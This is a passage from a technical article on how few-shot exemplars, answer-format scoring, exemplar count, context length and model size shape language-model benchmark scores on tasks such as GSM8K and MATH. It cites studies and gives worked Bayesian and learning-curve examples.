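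The evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that exemplars changed what these models wrote but rarely made them more accurate. This may not hold beyond the conditions of the study, because the models were instruction-tuned, every prompt already asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the main tests were mathematical. Cheng and colleagues suggest that recent models had seen large amounts of step-by-step reasoning in training. If that included problems like those in GSM8K, exemplars from the GSM8K training set would show the models little new. Exemplars could help more on a task with an unfamiliar procedure.

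### The weaker models that did gain

Cheng and colleagues repeated the seven selection methods on small and older models, again using repaired scoring. Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B became significantly more accurate with exemplars. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B were most accurate without them.

Size alone can't explain this, because Qwen 7B gained and the much smaller but newer Qwen2.5 1.5B did not. Cheng and colleagues think the older and weaker models lacked reasoning patterns that newer ones had learned in training. They compare the older models to novices who need worked examples. For these three models, a zero-shot score would be too low even if every answer were read correctly.

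The team attributes the gains to reasoning, arguing that the repaired scoring removed any benefit from format. This may go too far, because a weak model can solve a problem but leave its final answer unboxed or run on into another problem, and exemplars could reduce both faults. Someone would have to read the outputs to find out how many of the additional correct answers came from better reasoning.

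### What earlier experiments found

The idea that exemplars mostly convey format is older than these models. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They normally used 16 exemplars, each with a text and a label, such as a film review and "positive". Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points.

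Random labels are often right by chance, so Min and colleagues also tried labels that were always wrong. In three of four comparisons, the models kept at least 92% of the benefit of exemplars. In the fourth, GPT-J on classification tasks, performance fell by nearly 10%. Other changes mattered more. Using random English words as labels lowered performance by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label from the text, and replacing the texts with unrelated sentences usually lowered it by 3 to 16. The exemplars evidently supplied the kind of text to be labeled and the possible answers.

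These tasks did not require written reasoning, so the results don't carry over directly to chain-of-thought prompts. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) offers more direct evidence from a test that placed common-sense exemplars before arithmetic problems. The exemplars helped substantially when both they and the arithmetic problems were multiple choice, but much less when the problems required a number as the answer. In both cases, an instruction to reason step by step, without exemplars, worked even better.

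Other experiments from 2022 show that exemplars could convey more than how to write the final answer. When Wei and colleagues moved the reasoning in their exemplars to after the answer, most of the benefit on GSM8K disappeared, so the models needed to write their reasoning before the answer. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, used exemplars with invalid reasoning and still got over 80 to 90% of the performance they got with valid reasoning. The steps' relevance to the question and their sensible order mattered much more than their validity.

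Together these results suggest that exemplars taught the 2022 models more than an answer format. They seem to have taught the models to write relevant steps in order before answering, but not necessarily to do the mathematics correctly. Later models learned to write such steps during instruction tuning, which would explain why Cheng and colleagues found that exemplars added so little.

### When exemplars fail to supply the format

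Exemplars can set the answer format only if the model copies it. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the AI company Hugging Face, put five exemplars before each of 1,324 difficult MATH problems. To get credit, a model had to end with a sentence that began "Final answer is" and closed with "I hope it is correct." Many models wrote correct answers in other formats and received no credit for them.

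In the forum thread *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, ChuckMcSneed asked why the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 72B scored far below its own base model on the leaderboard. The leaderboard's staff replied that the model wasn't following the format of the exemplars, a problem they had also noticed in other heavily instruction-tuned models. The extra training that made the model easier to use had also lowered its few-shot score.

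The staff initially defended the rule. In another thread, *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, SandInTheDunes argued that users care whether an answer is right. The staff replied that users also need models to follow examples, such as when they want data in a particular layout. Following examples is reasonable to test, but a single score that mixes it with mathematics doesn't measure either well.

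Hugging Face later changed its mind and rescored all 3,751 models with a more tolerant program, as *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes. The old program failed to extract answers from sentences such as "Concluding he has `\boxed{5}` cars", couldn't parse some expressions, including "100%", and treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers. The average score rose by 4.66 points, or 61 problems. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled, those for DeepSeek models almost tripled, and some models moved up 200 places or more.

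The leaderboard scores were few-shot, so the errors run in the opposite direction from those in Cheng's first comparison. In that comparison, exemplars kept a careless scoring program from misgrading models' answers. On the leaderboard, the program required answers to imitate the exemplars, so the few-shot score underestimated models whose answers didn't.

Newer models can still lose points this way. In *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues tested Qwen3 models in 2026 without exemplars and with thinking mode off. One prompt asked for a boxed answer, and another for a last line beginning "Answer:". A different program read each format. The table combines results from MATH-500 and two years of AIME, weighted by number of questions.

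| Model | Boxed answer | "Answer:" line, as scored | "Answer:" line, after crediting correct boxed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 74.7% | 35.6% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 74.4% | 55.2% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 77.1% | 48.5% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76.1% | 48.4% | 51.1% |

The smaller models often boxed their answers despite the instruction. Crediting those answers recovers about half the loss for the 4B and 8B models, but only 10 to 14% for the two larger ones. The format also changes the ranking, since the 8B model comes first with the "Answer:" line and last with the box.

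Sang and colleagues think the unfamiliar instruction also made the models reason worse. That may be right, but their scoring program for boxed answers accepted equivalent expressions, while the other program required an exact match, so a model that wrote 0.5 where the answer key had 1/2 could still lose the point. Some of the remaining loss may therefore be scoring error too.

### Telling a scoring repair from a real gain

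The first premise, that the program scores the answer the model gave, is often false, and scoring errors can favour either kind of prompt. In Cheng's study, correcting the scoring for both kinds of prompt removed the apparent gain from exemplars for most of the stronger models.

If the exemplars still give an advantage after the scoring is fixed, a tester can replace them with a plain description of the required format, or keep their answer lines and blank out the reasoning. If the gain disappears when only the reasoning is blanked out, that suggests the written steps were helping. Reading a sample of the outputs would show whether the steps helped the model solve problems or only finish its answers.

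Testers sometimes choose the number of exemplars only to get answers in the right format. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (2024) used four on GSM8K because its models, which included Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B, didn't consistently answer in the required form with fewer. The original plan was to use none. A number chosen for this reason may be far from the number at which a model solves the most problems.

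This issue now arises less often for models with instruction tuning or similar training. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 12*, evaluations of such models had moved to zero-shot prompting by early 2025, and exemplars are now very rare. The issue still arises for base models. Cheng and colleagues left these models out of their main experiments after finding that they often repeated themselves or failed to follow the instruction, faults that exemplars can correct. Exemplars may therefore do more for a base model than fix its answer format, although they can also limit its reasoning.

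## How accuracy changes as exemplars are added

Testers can check whether a fixed number of exemplars is enough by measuring a model's in-context learning curve, A(k), from zero exemplars to as many as fit in the prompt. Each point should be an average over several sets of exemplars.

A count k is large enough for a model if no larger count would raise its accuracy by more than a small margin ε, which the tester chooses:

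A(k′) ≤ A(k) + ε for every k′ > k

This holds once k is large enough that accuracy has leveled off. If accuracy instead rises and then falls as k grows, this also holds past the peak, where the model would do better with fewer exemplars.

### Exemplars as evidence about the task

Many accuracy curves rise steeply at first and then flatten. One explanation is that exemplars are evidence about which task the prompt contains. For example, if each exemplar pairs a country with a city, the model has to work out whether the task is to name the country's capital or its largest city.

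Say the exemplars follow the capital rule, but the model starts with a weight of only 10% on that rule and 90% on the other. Under the capital rule it would give the right city a probability of 80%, because it doesn't know every capital. Under the largest-city rule it would give that city 20%. (All these numbers are invented, and they treat every exemplar as equally informative.) Bayes' theorem then gives the effect of one exemplar:

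1. Multiply each rule's weight by the probability it gave to the exemplar. This gives 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for the capital rule and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the other.
2. Divide both by their sum, 0.26, so that they add up to 1. The weights are now 31% and 69%.
3. Average the two rules' predictions using the new weights. The next correct city gets a probability of 0.31 × 0.8 + 0.69 × 0.2, or about 38%.

Each further exemplar repeats these steps.

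| Exemplars | Weight on the capital rule | Probability of the correct city |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 26% |
| 1 | 31% | 38% |
| 2 | 64% | 58% |
| 3 | 88% | 73% |
| 4 | 97% | 78% |
| 8 | over 99.9% | 80% |

Accuracy levels off at 80% because by then the model is already using the right rule, and more exemplars don't supply the capitals it is missing.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this reasoning into a formula for the whole curve. After k exemplars, the expected probability that the model gives to the next one is

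p(k) = Σₘ ρₘ (Pₘ)^(ck+1) / Σₘ ρₘ (Pₘ)^(ck)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- k is the exemplar count.
- m numbers the tasks that the model might be facing, from 1 to M, and each sum runs over all of them.
- ρₘ is the weight on task m before any exemplars. These weights add up to 1.
- Pₘ is the probability that task m gives to an exemplar of the kind in the prompt.
- c is the efficiency, or how strongly each exemplar shifts the weights. Arora and colleagues write it as K, but c avoids confusion with the exemplar count.

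With two tasks and c = 1, the formula gives the values in the table above. With c = 0.25, eight exemplars have the same effect as two do at c = 1, so the probability is 58% at k = 8 and reaches 80% at k = 32. A model with c = 0.25 can recall just as many capitals, but it would score much lower on a test with eight exemplars.

Once the right task has most of the weight, each additional exemplar multiplies the remaining shortfall by a nearly constant factor. That factor is (P⁻/P⁺)ᶜ, where P⁺ is an exemplar's probability under the right task and P⁻ is its probability under the closest rival. In the original example, it is 0.25. An exemplar that fits both tasks about equally well, such as "France: Paris", hardly helps because its factor is close to 1. "Australia: Canberra" is far more useful because it fits the right task much better than the rival.

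The formula's value can rise or stay level as k grows but can never fall, so it can't explain a curve that clearly falls. The formula also describes probabilities, whereas most benchmarks record whether an answer was right. Under greedy decoding, the model's answer can switch from wrong to right as soon as the correct answer becomes the most probable one.

### How well the formula fits

Arora and colleagues first tested the formula on models they trained themselves, so that they knew which tasks the training text contained. The text was an equal mix of output from five random generators. The models used the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and had 1 to 16 layers and about 8 to 114 million parameters. All received about the same amount of training compute. The models with one or two layers did not learn from exemplars, so the averages cover only those with at least three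 layers (about 22 million parameters or more).

The researchers compared their formula with three others that aren't based on a theory of tasks. They divided the typical error by the average probability, so 0.03 means the formula was typically off by 3% of that average. In one comparison, they fitted each formula to the whole curve. In the other, they fitted it to the first 5% of the points and used it to predict the rest.

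| Formula | Fitted to the whole curve | Predicted from the first 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.0279 | 0.0493 |
| Power law | 0.0274 | 0.0621 |
| Logistic | 0.0268 | 0.0814 |
| Bounded power law | 0.0272 | 0.1138 |

All four describe a complete curve about equally well. The Bayesian formula best predicted the rest of the curve, which is more useful to someone who has only few-exemplar scores. That result depended on a simplification that made many of the Pₘ values equal. Without it, the formula had many more values to fit, and its prediction error rose to 0.1820, the highest of all.

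The fitted values also made sense. The starting weights were roughly equal for the five generators, matching the training text, and longer exemplars generally had higher efficiency.

On seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with up to 405 billion parameters, the average error was about 0.16 for every formula, and most of the differences between formulas were not statistically significant. Since non-Bayesian formulas fit as well, Arora and colleagues don't claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian learners. The account is a reasonable explanation of why curves flatten, but using it to predict a particular model's score at 100 exemplars from its score at eight would be risky.

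### The error that exemplars can't remove

In the example with capitals, the model can make two kinds of error. It may be unsure of the rule, or it may be sure of the rule but not know the answer. In *Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods* (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, volume 27, 2026), Hu, Zhang and colleagues proved a general version of this split for exemplars with written reasoning.

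They define the error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the correct distribution of answers and the model's distribution. This measure is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. They show that

error ≤ prompting error + pretraining error

The prompting error comes from having too few exemplars to identify the task. The pretraining error comes from what the model failed to learn in training, and it would remain even if the task were obvious. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of exemplars, the prompting error is no larger than a constant times

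(H × b × N) / (δ × √π) × e^(−λk)

Here H is the number of reasoning steps, including the answer, and b is the largest difference between the model's log-probability for a next step and the true log-probability. N is the number of other tasks that would lead to different answers, and π is the right task's share of the training data. The most important symbol is λ, which measures how easily a single exemplar distinguishes the right task from the most similar wrong one.

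The exponential comes from multiplying probabilities. If the exemplars are independent, each one multiplies the relative weight of a wrong task by about e^(−λ) or less, in a suitable average, so k exemplars multiply it by about e^(−λk) or less. Cutting this bound to a tenth takes about 2.3/λ more exemplars, which is about 5 when λ = 0.5 and 23 when λ = 0.1. A task that is 100 times rarer in the training data has a bound 10 times as high, so it needs the same 2.3/λ extra exemplars to compensate.

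This gives a reason why a fixed number of exemplars could be enough for one model or task but not for another. If the prompting error is still large at k = 8, the score is too low, and more exemplars could raise it. If only the pretraining error is left, adding exemplars won't help.

Hu and colleagues checked the prediction on small transformers trained from scratch to learn numerical functions from exemplars. When the function was a small neural network, the error fell exponentially up to about 20 exemplars and then levelled off near zero. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests, the exponential decline lasted until about 65 exemplars. On the decision trees, a transformer given intermediate steps had a lower error with few exemplars than one given only answers, but with 100 exemplars both had an error of about 0.12.

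### Where real prompts break the assumptions

The proof needs several assumptions, and ordinary benchmark prompts violate most of them to some degree.

Hu and colleagues assume that the exemplars are independent draws from one task. However, test designers usually write or select exemplars as a set, often to cover different kinds of problem. Eight exemplars that all illustrate the same trick contain less information than eight independent ones. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and describe a more general model that allows dependence.

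**The tasks are clearly separated.** Any task that leads to different answers from the right one must differ from it by at least λ. For instance, exemplars with only whole-number answers can't show whether to round 2.5 up or down, however many there are.

The theorem assumes that the training data covered the task. If π is zero, the bound is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. This is probably not a concern for school mathematics, but it could be for a company's private procedure.

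Hu and colleagues assume that the test question comes from the same distribution as the exemplars. Wei and colleagues used the same eight exemplars for four different benchmarks, so this assumption could not have held for all four. Hu and colleagues also extend their result to mild mismatches, with a larger bound.

If exemplars are independent, their order also shouldn't matter, since multiplying the same numbers in a different order gives the same product. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-3.5 violated a related requirement for Bayesian prediction. They reply that their theorem assumes a model trained on data from their own mathematical framework, a condition commercial models may not meet. The theorem could therefore be correct but may not describe the models people actually test.

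Accuracy can fall at high exemplar counts without contradicting the split, because the pretraining error depends on the prompt and the guarantee covers only prompts no longer than the training sequences. A model that handles long prompts badly can gain information about the task from extra exemplars and still make more mistakes.

### How a fixed count can invent a difference

Suppose two models have curves with the shape that the theory suggests:

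A(k) = 80 − 40rᵏ

Both score 40% with no exemplars and approach 80% as k grows. The number r is the share of the shortfall that remains after each exemplar, so a smaller r means faster learning.

| Exemplars | Model with r = 0.6 | Model with r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 4 | 74.8% | 53.8% |
| 8 | 79.3% | 62.8% |
| 16 | 80.0% | 72.6% |
| 32 | 80.0% | 78.6% |
| 64 | 80.0% | 80.0% |

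Both models can reach the same accuracy, but to get within one point of 80%, the first needs 8 exemplars and the second needs 36. The first model is ahead by about 21 points with 4 exemplars, the usual number for MATH, and by 16.5 points with 8.

Comparing models at a fixed number of exemplars can also reverse their ranking. If the slower model's accuracy followed the curve 85 − 45 × 0.9ᵏ, approaching 85%, it would score 65.6% with eight exemplars, nearly 14 points below the first model. It would be ahead from 21 exemplars on.

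These models aren't equal, because learning from fewer exemplars is itself an ability, and someone who will only ever provide eight exemplars should prefer the faster learner. But a single score can't separate how quickly a model learns a task from how well it performs the task afterwards, and readers of a GSM8K score usually want to know how well it performs.

Testing at more exemplar counts helps to estimate a model's ceiling. The slower model scores 62.8% with 8 exemplars, 72.6% with 16 and 76.8% with 24. The gains are 9.8 and 4.2 points, so the second is about 43% of the first. If gains keep shrinking at that rate, the remaining ones add up to about 3.2 points, which gives the correct ceiling of 80%. However, this calculation is sensitive to noise. If the third score were one point too high, the estimated ceiling would be almost 84%, and errors of that size are common on GSM8K. It is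 safer to keep adding exemplars until the score stops rising.

### What measured curves look like

Real accuracy curves are less tidy. In *AdapShot*, Ou, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy with up to 1,024 exemplars and argue against using a fixed number of them. Their results for Qwen2.5 7B include GSM8K, SVAMP, MathQA (a multiple-choice mathematics test) and QNLI (in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question).

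| Exemplars | GSM8K | SVAMP | MathQA | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.6% | 13.6% | 1.2% | 20.3% |
| 8 | 30.5% | 10.7% | 35.0% | 54.1% |
| 256 | 45.0% | 14.6% | 48.3% | 78.0% |
| 512 | 58.1% | 45.6% | 23.2% | 76.8% |
| 1,024 | out of memory | out of memory | out of memory | 66.7% |

On GSM8K, eight exemplars gave the lowest score. The best number of exemplars varied by task and by model. Going from 256 to 512 tripled accuracy on SVAMP but halved it on MathQA, and on QNLI the best number for Llama 3.2 3B was 512.

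These figures probably reflect scoring problems as well as ability. QNLI has two possible answers, so a model that guesses should get about half of the questions right. Ou and colleagues counted only exact matches, and the zero-shot accuracy of 20.3% suggests that many answers did not match the required wording. Some of the rise from zero exemplars may therefore be the format effect that Cheng and colleagues found, although this doesn't easily explain why accuracy later falls.

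*How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to the possible labels. It tested five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on QNLI and two similar benchmarks. A few exemplars that represented each label did at least as well as larger numbers, though the best choice depended on the model and the dataset. When the prompt contained only one exemplar, the label of that exemplar alone significantly affected accuracy for most models.

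### Which exemplars, and how many

When accuracy rises as exemplars are added, some of the added exemplars may not contribute. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *From Few to Many*, using Gemini 1.5 Pro on three difficult reasoning tasks. The model wrote the reasoning for the exemplars, and the researchers kept only solutions with correct answers.

They first measured accuracy with many random subsets of the exemplars. Then they fitted a statistical model that predicted accuracy from which exemplars were present, and used it to rank the exemplars by estimated contribution. Finally, they built some prompts from the highest-ranked exemplars and others from the lowest-ranked, and tested both kinds on separate questions.

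On a task about ambiguous pronouns, fewer than 20 of the best exemplars gave almost as high an accuracy as all 42. On a task of identifying the shape that a piece of drawing code produces, the best 10 gave at least as high an accuracy as the worst 30. With well-chosen exemplars, accuracy on this task peaked early and then declined, although the overall trend rose almost throughout. On the third task, logical deduction, the overall trend rose, levelled off and then fell.

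Wan and colleagues suggest that adding exemplars often helps because it raises the chance of including the influential ones. If 5 of 42 exemplars are influential, eight chosen at random will include at least one 67% of the time, and 20 will do so 97% of the time. Average accuracy would then rise with the number of exemplars even if the model needed only one influential exemplar. Scores would also vary a lot between sets of eight, as Wan and colleagues observed for sets of the same size.

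This seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that careful selection barely helped on GSM8K and MATH. The tasks may explain the difference, since models have probably seen much less drawing code labeled with the shape it draws than school mathematics. Wan and colleagues also chose exemplars by their measured effect on the score, while most of Cheng's methods did not.

Irrelevant reasoning in exemplars can lower accuracy. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4 equations such as "Paris + Beijing = 118", in which each city's name stands for its longitude. With ten exemplars, GPT-4 solved 59.5% of new equations when the exemplars showed only answers and 81.5% when they also explained the method. When the written steps instead contained true but irrelevant facts about population, accuracy fell to 2.5%. A tester who saw only that last score could easily conclude that GPT-4 could not do the task.

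There is less evidence for newer models. In *M³P-R1* (2026), GPT-5.2 made only marginal or inconsistent gains on a robot motion-planning task when given two or four exemplars instead of one. The paper concludes that prompting alone is not a reliable way to get models to do this kind of planning. But four exemplars may be too few to support that conclusion. If accuracy with k exemplars followed the curve 80 − 40 × 0.97ᵏ, it would rise by only 3.4 points between one exemplar and four, but would reach 74.3% at 64.

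### A model can learn to use more exemplars

If accuracy doesn't rise as exemplars are added, the extra exemplars may contain no useful new information, or the model may be unable to use them. *MachineLearningLM* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to tell which. In its tests, each exemplar is a row of numbers or text with a label, and the model must label new rows. The researchers removed the column names so that models couldn't rely on what they already knew about the subject.

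They trained Qwen2.5 7B further on about three million artificial tasks of this kind, with up to 1,024 exemplars each. At first the model learned to imitate a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees. They then tested the model on real datasets from fields such as finance and healthcare.

| Exemplars | MachineLearningLM | Qwen2.5 7B | o3-mini | GPT-5-mini | Random forest |
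|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 58.4% | 51.8% | 57.0% | 57.8% | 59.1% |
| 64 | 70.0% | 57.2% | 59.6% | 60.4% | 71.4% |
| 512 | 75.3% | 60.1% | 58.8% | 62.5% | 77.7% |

Between 8 and 512 exemplars, MachineLearningLM gained almost 17 points, while OpenAI's commercial models o3-mini and GPT-5-mini gained 1.8 and 4.7. The random forest gained 18.6 points from the same kind of data, so the exemplars contained information that o3-mini and GPT-5-mini weren't using.

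MachineLearningLM, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini are within 1.4 points of each other at k = 8 but 16.5 points apart at k = 512. Testing them with only eight exemplars would therefore miss a real difference, whereas in the worked example eight exemplars made equal models score differently. More exemplars would hardly raise o3-mini's score. In Hu's terms, most of its remaining error is pretraining error, which Dong and colleagues reduced for Qwen by training it further.

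These tasks involve labels without written reasoning, so they don't show how much GPT-5-mini would gain on mathematics. Including a chain of thought in every exemplar can also change how accuracy varies with the number of exemplars. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that gains from large numbers of such exemplars are unstable for models not trained to reason.

### How context length limits the curve

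A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. The instructions, exemplars, test question and answer must all fit within it. If the window is L tokens long, everything except the exemplars takes s tokens, and the average exemplar takes e tokens, the prompt can include at most (L − s)/e exemplars, rounded down.

Older models reached this limit quickly. LLaMA 65B, released in 2023, had a window of 2,048 tokens. With 400 tokens set aside and exemplars of 300 tokens each (illustrative lengths), it could take five. *RESPROMPT* (Jiang, Shakeri and colleagues, 2023) ran into this limit with exemplars whose reasoning repeats earlier results wherever a later step needs them, which made them so long that no more than five fitted. Its plot of GSM8K accuracy against exemplar count therefore shows the five-exemplar score at both 6 and 8, as the text explains. Someone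 who looked only at the plot might take the flat stretch to mean that six exemplars were enough, when the model had never received more than five.

The larger LLaMA 2 70B could take all eight of these exemplars. It scored 65.3% on GSM8K with eight and 67.5% with four, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The context window now rarely limits how many exemplars a prompt can include. At 150 tokens per exemplar, the million-token window of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would hold more than 6,000, or most of the GSM8K training set. Memory and time are tighter limits. Standard attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so doubling the length of a prompt roughly quadruples the attention computation. These limits are why several of Ou's curves stop at 512 exemplars.

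The format of exemplars affects how many fit in a prompt. Dong and colleagues replaced sentences such as "the first feature is 0.1234" with compact rows of whole numbers from 0 to 999. They estimate that this fits about three times as many exemplars into a prompt for Qwen and more than five times as many for Llama 3, which splits numbers into fewer tokens. A test that fills the context window would therefore use different numbers of exemplars for different models, even if their windows were the same size.

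Arora and colleagues found that many models did worse near the end of their context windows, and left out the last 10% of each curve. Accuracy can also drop well before the window is full. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), replacing random exemplars with ones retrieved from the training problems cut accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. The retrieved problems were harder and their solutions much longer. When the researchers used fewer retrieved exemplars, so that the prompt was as long as it had been with random ones, accuracy returned to about 68%. The longer prompts may have made it hard for the model to focus on the important steps. Adding exemplars changes both the evidence about the task and the length of the prompt. A tester can separate the two effects by comparing short and long exemplars at the same count.

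## Model size and the value of exemplars

Testers who give the same eight exemplars to an 8-billion-parameter model and a 540-billion-parameter model rely on the fourth premise, that a number of exemplars that is high enough for one model size is high enough for all. There are two reasons to doubt this, and they point in opposite directions.

Larger models may benefit more from exemplars. If a large model can work out a complicated rule from examples and a small one can't, eight exemplars may leave much of the large model's ability unused and almost none of the small model's. The usual tests would then underestimate large models most, and the true difference between large and small models would be larger than the measured one.

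Alternatively, larger models may need exemplars less. A large model may recognise a task from the question alone, while a small model needs several exemplars to identify it. In that case, testing with few exemplars would underestimate small models most and exaggerate the lead of large ones.

Many studies compare scores with and without exemplars. This shows how much a model has gained so far, which is different from how much it would gain from more exemplars. Here are three invented models that all score 40% without exemplars:

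| Model | Score with 8 exemplars | Ceiling | Gain from 8 exemplars | Gain still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 43.4% | 50% | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| Large, learns quickly | 79.3% | 80% | 39.3 | 0.7 |
| Large, learns slowly | 53.5% | 80% | 13.5 | 26.5 |

Both large models gain more from eight exemplars than the small one does, but the eight-exemplar score badly underestimates only the large model that learns slowly. A tester has to try several exemplar counts at each model size to find out which sizes are underestimated when the count is fixed.

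### The 2022 results by model size

Wei and colleagues tested several sizes from each of three model families. On GSM8K, each model got eight exemplars, either with answers only or with written reasoning, and scored as follows:

| Model | Answers only | With reasoning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 4.9% | 4.1% | −0.8 |
| PaLM 62B | 9.6% | 29.9% | +20.3 |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9% | 56.9% | +39.0 |
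| LaMDA 8B | 3.2% | 1.6% | −1.6 |
| LaMDA 68B | 5.7% | 8.2% | +2.5 |
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5% | 14.3% | +7.8 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 4.0% | 2.4% | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 175B | 15.6% | 46.9% | +31.3 |

Wei and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting is an "emergent ability of model scale" that brings gains only in models of about 100 billion parameters. Their results don't fit a threshold that high. PaLM 62B gained 20 points, over twice as much as the larger LaMDA 137B. In an appendix, they put the threshold much lower, stating that chain-of-thought prompting hurt most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

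Chain-of-thought exemplars sometimes helped even a model with 8 billion parameters. PaLM 8B's scores rose on four of the five arithmetic benchmarks, and its small drop on the fifth, GSM8K, could easily be due to chance. On MultiArith, a set of easier problems with several steps, its score rose from 4.2% to 15.8%. Its accuracy at judging whether sentences about sports were plausible rose from 55.1% to 75.2%.

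The difficulty of GSM8K may help explain why the gains look so sudden. If a problem takes four steps and all of them must be right, a model that gets each step right 50% of the time solves 6% of such problems, one at 70% solves 24%, and one at 90% solves 66%. Steady improvement on single steps therefore looks like a jump in the final score, and the jump comes earlier on problems with fewer steps.

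Wei and colleagues also read 45 of PaLM 62B's wrong answers. They attributed 20 to misunderstanding the problem, 18 to a missing step and 7 to other faults. PaLM 540B corrected a substantial share of each kind. In one problem, someone cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces. PaLM 62B multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while PaLM 540B converted the feet to inches and got 8. Both models had seen the same exemplars, so more exemplars of the same kind might not have helped PaLM 62B much.

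These experiments show that written reasoning helped larger models more than smaller ones in 2022. They don't show which sizes would have gained from more exemplars, because Wei and colleagues varied the number of exemplars with reasoning for only one model, LaMDA 137B.

### Small models released since 2025

The low scores of small models in the 2022 table are out of date, and a small model no longer needs exemplars to write a useful chain of thought. Qwen3 4B, which has less than 1% of PaLM 540B's parameters, solved about three-quarters of the much harder problems in Sang and colleagues' 2026 tests, without exemplars or thinking mode.

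Exemplars can still affect small and large models differently. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) compares zero-shot scores with scores under five exemplar settings. Qwen3.5 2B fell from 58.2% to 39.2% or less in every setting, while Qwen3.5 27B rose from 91.8% to at least 96.7%. Qwen3.5 9B scored 84.5% zero-shot and between 46.1% and 93.9% with exemplars, depending on the setting.

The older Qwen2.5 models in the same comparison don't follow this pattern of larger models using exemplars better. Qwen2.5 7B gained at least 15 points in every setting, whereas Qwen2.5 32B lost 42 points in one setting and gained 20 in another.

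### When exemplars define the task

The idea that larger models benefit more from exemplars goes back to GPT-3. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, GPT-3's few-shot prompts typically contained 10 to 100 exemplars, and larger models often benefited more from them. *The Impact of Model Scaling on Seen and Unseen Language Performance* (2025) reports a similar pattern for older multilingual models on text classification. With two exemplars instead of none, larger models gained more in five of six comparisons, and smaller models got worse in four of six.

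San Joaquin and Haroen (2022), in *Understanding How Model Size Affects Few-shot Instruction Prompting*, varied both model size and the number of exemplars. Each of their 300 questions showed a sentence with one adjective marked, followed by two versions labelled A and B. The model had to choose the version that replaced the adjective with its opposite, answering with a letter and no reasoning. They tested four OPT models (125 million to 2.7 billion parameters) and four InstructGPT models (the largest with about 175 billion) with 0, 1, 2 and 10 exemplars.

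Without exemplars, accuracy was about the same at every model size. With one or two, the larger InstructGPT models tended to do worse, and the largest did worst. This trend weakened with ten exemplars, the only condition in which the largest OPT model was the most accurate in its family. San Joaquin and Haroen conclude that additional exemplars help larger models disproportionately. On this task, a test with one or two exemplars would therefore have underestimated the largest models most.

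They suggest that larger models have memorised more ordinary sentences and need more exemplars to override them. A simpler explanation is that the models copied the exemplar's letter. In their paper's sample prompt, the answer to the only exemplar is B, the right answer to the test question is A, and the model chooses B. A larger model could pick up a false pattern like "the answer is B" faster, and ten exemplars with mixed answers would correct it. The effect was also weak, and with 300 questions a score can easily be off by five or six points.

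Experiments with invented rules avoid some of these problems because a model can't have memorised the answers. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 rules that turn one string of eight bits into another, for example by reversing it. They replaced 0 and 1 with random digits and gave Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters up to 128 exemplars without reasoning. Larger models were generally more accurate, and accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of exemplars doubled. Four of the seven doublings from 1 to 128 exemplars come after 8, so a tester who stopped at 8 would miss more than half of the rise.

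Exemplars also show the answer format, which could account for some of these gains. *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities* (2026) removes this effect by taking a model's score when the exemplars pair inputs with the wrong outputs and subtracting it from the score when the pairs are correct. Both prompts show the same format, so the difference reflects what the model learned from the pairing. For Qwen3, the difference grew with model size up to 8 billion parameters and levelled off at 14 billion.

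Very small models seem to benefit little from additional exemplars of this kind. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025), cutting the exemplars from ten to one on 19 simple function tasks clearly lowered the scores of models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters but hardly affected a model with 0.13 billion. On standard benchmarks, going from three exemplars to one made almost no difference at any of these sizes.

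### Altered arithmetic with up to 512 exemplars

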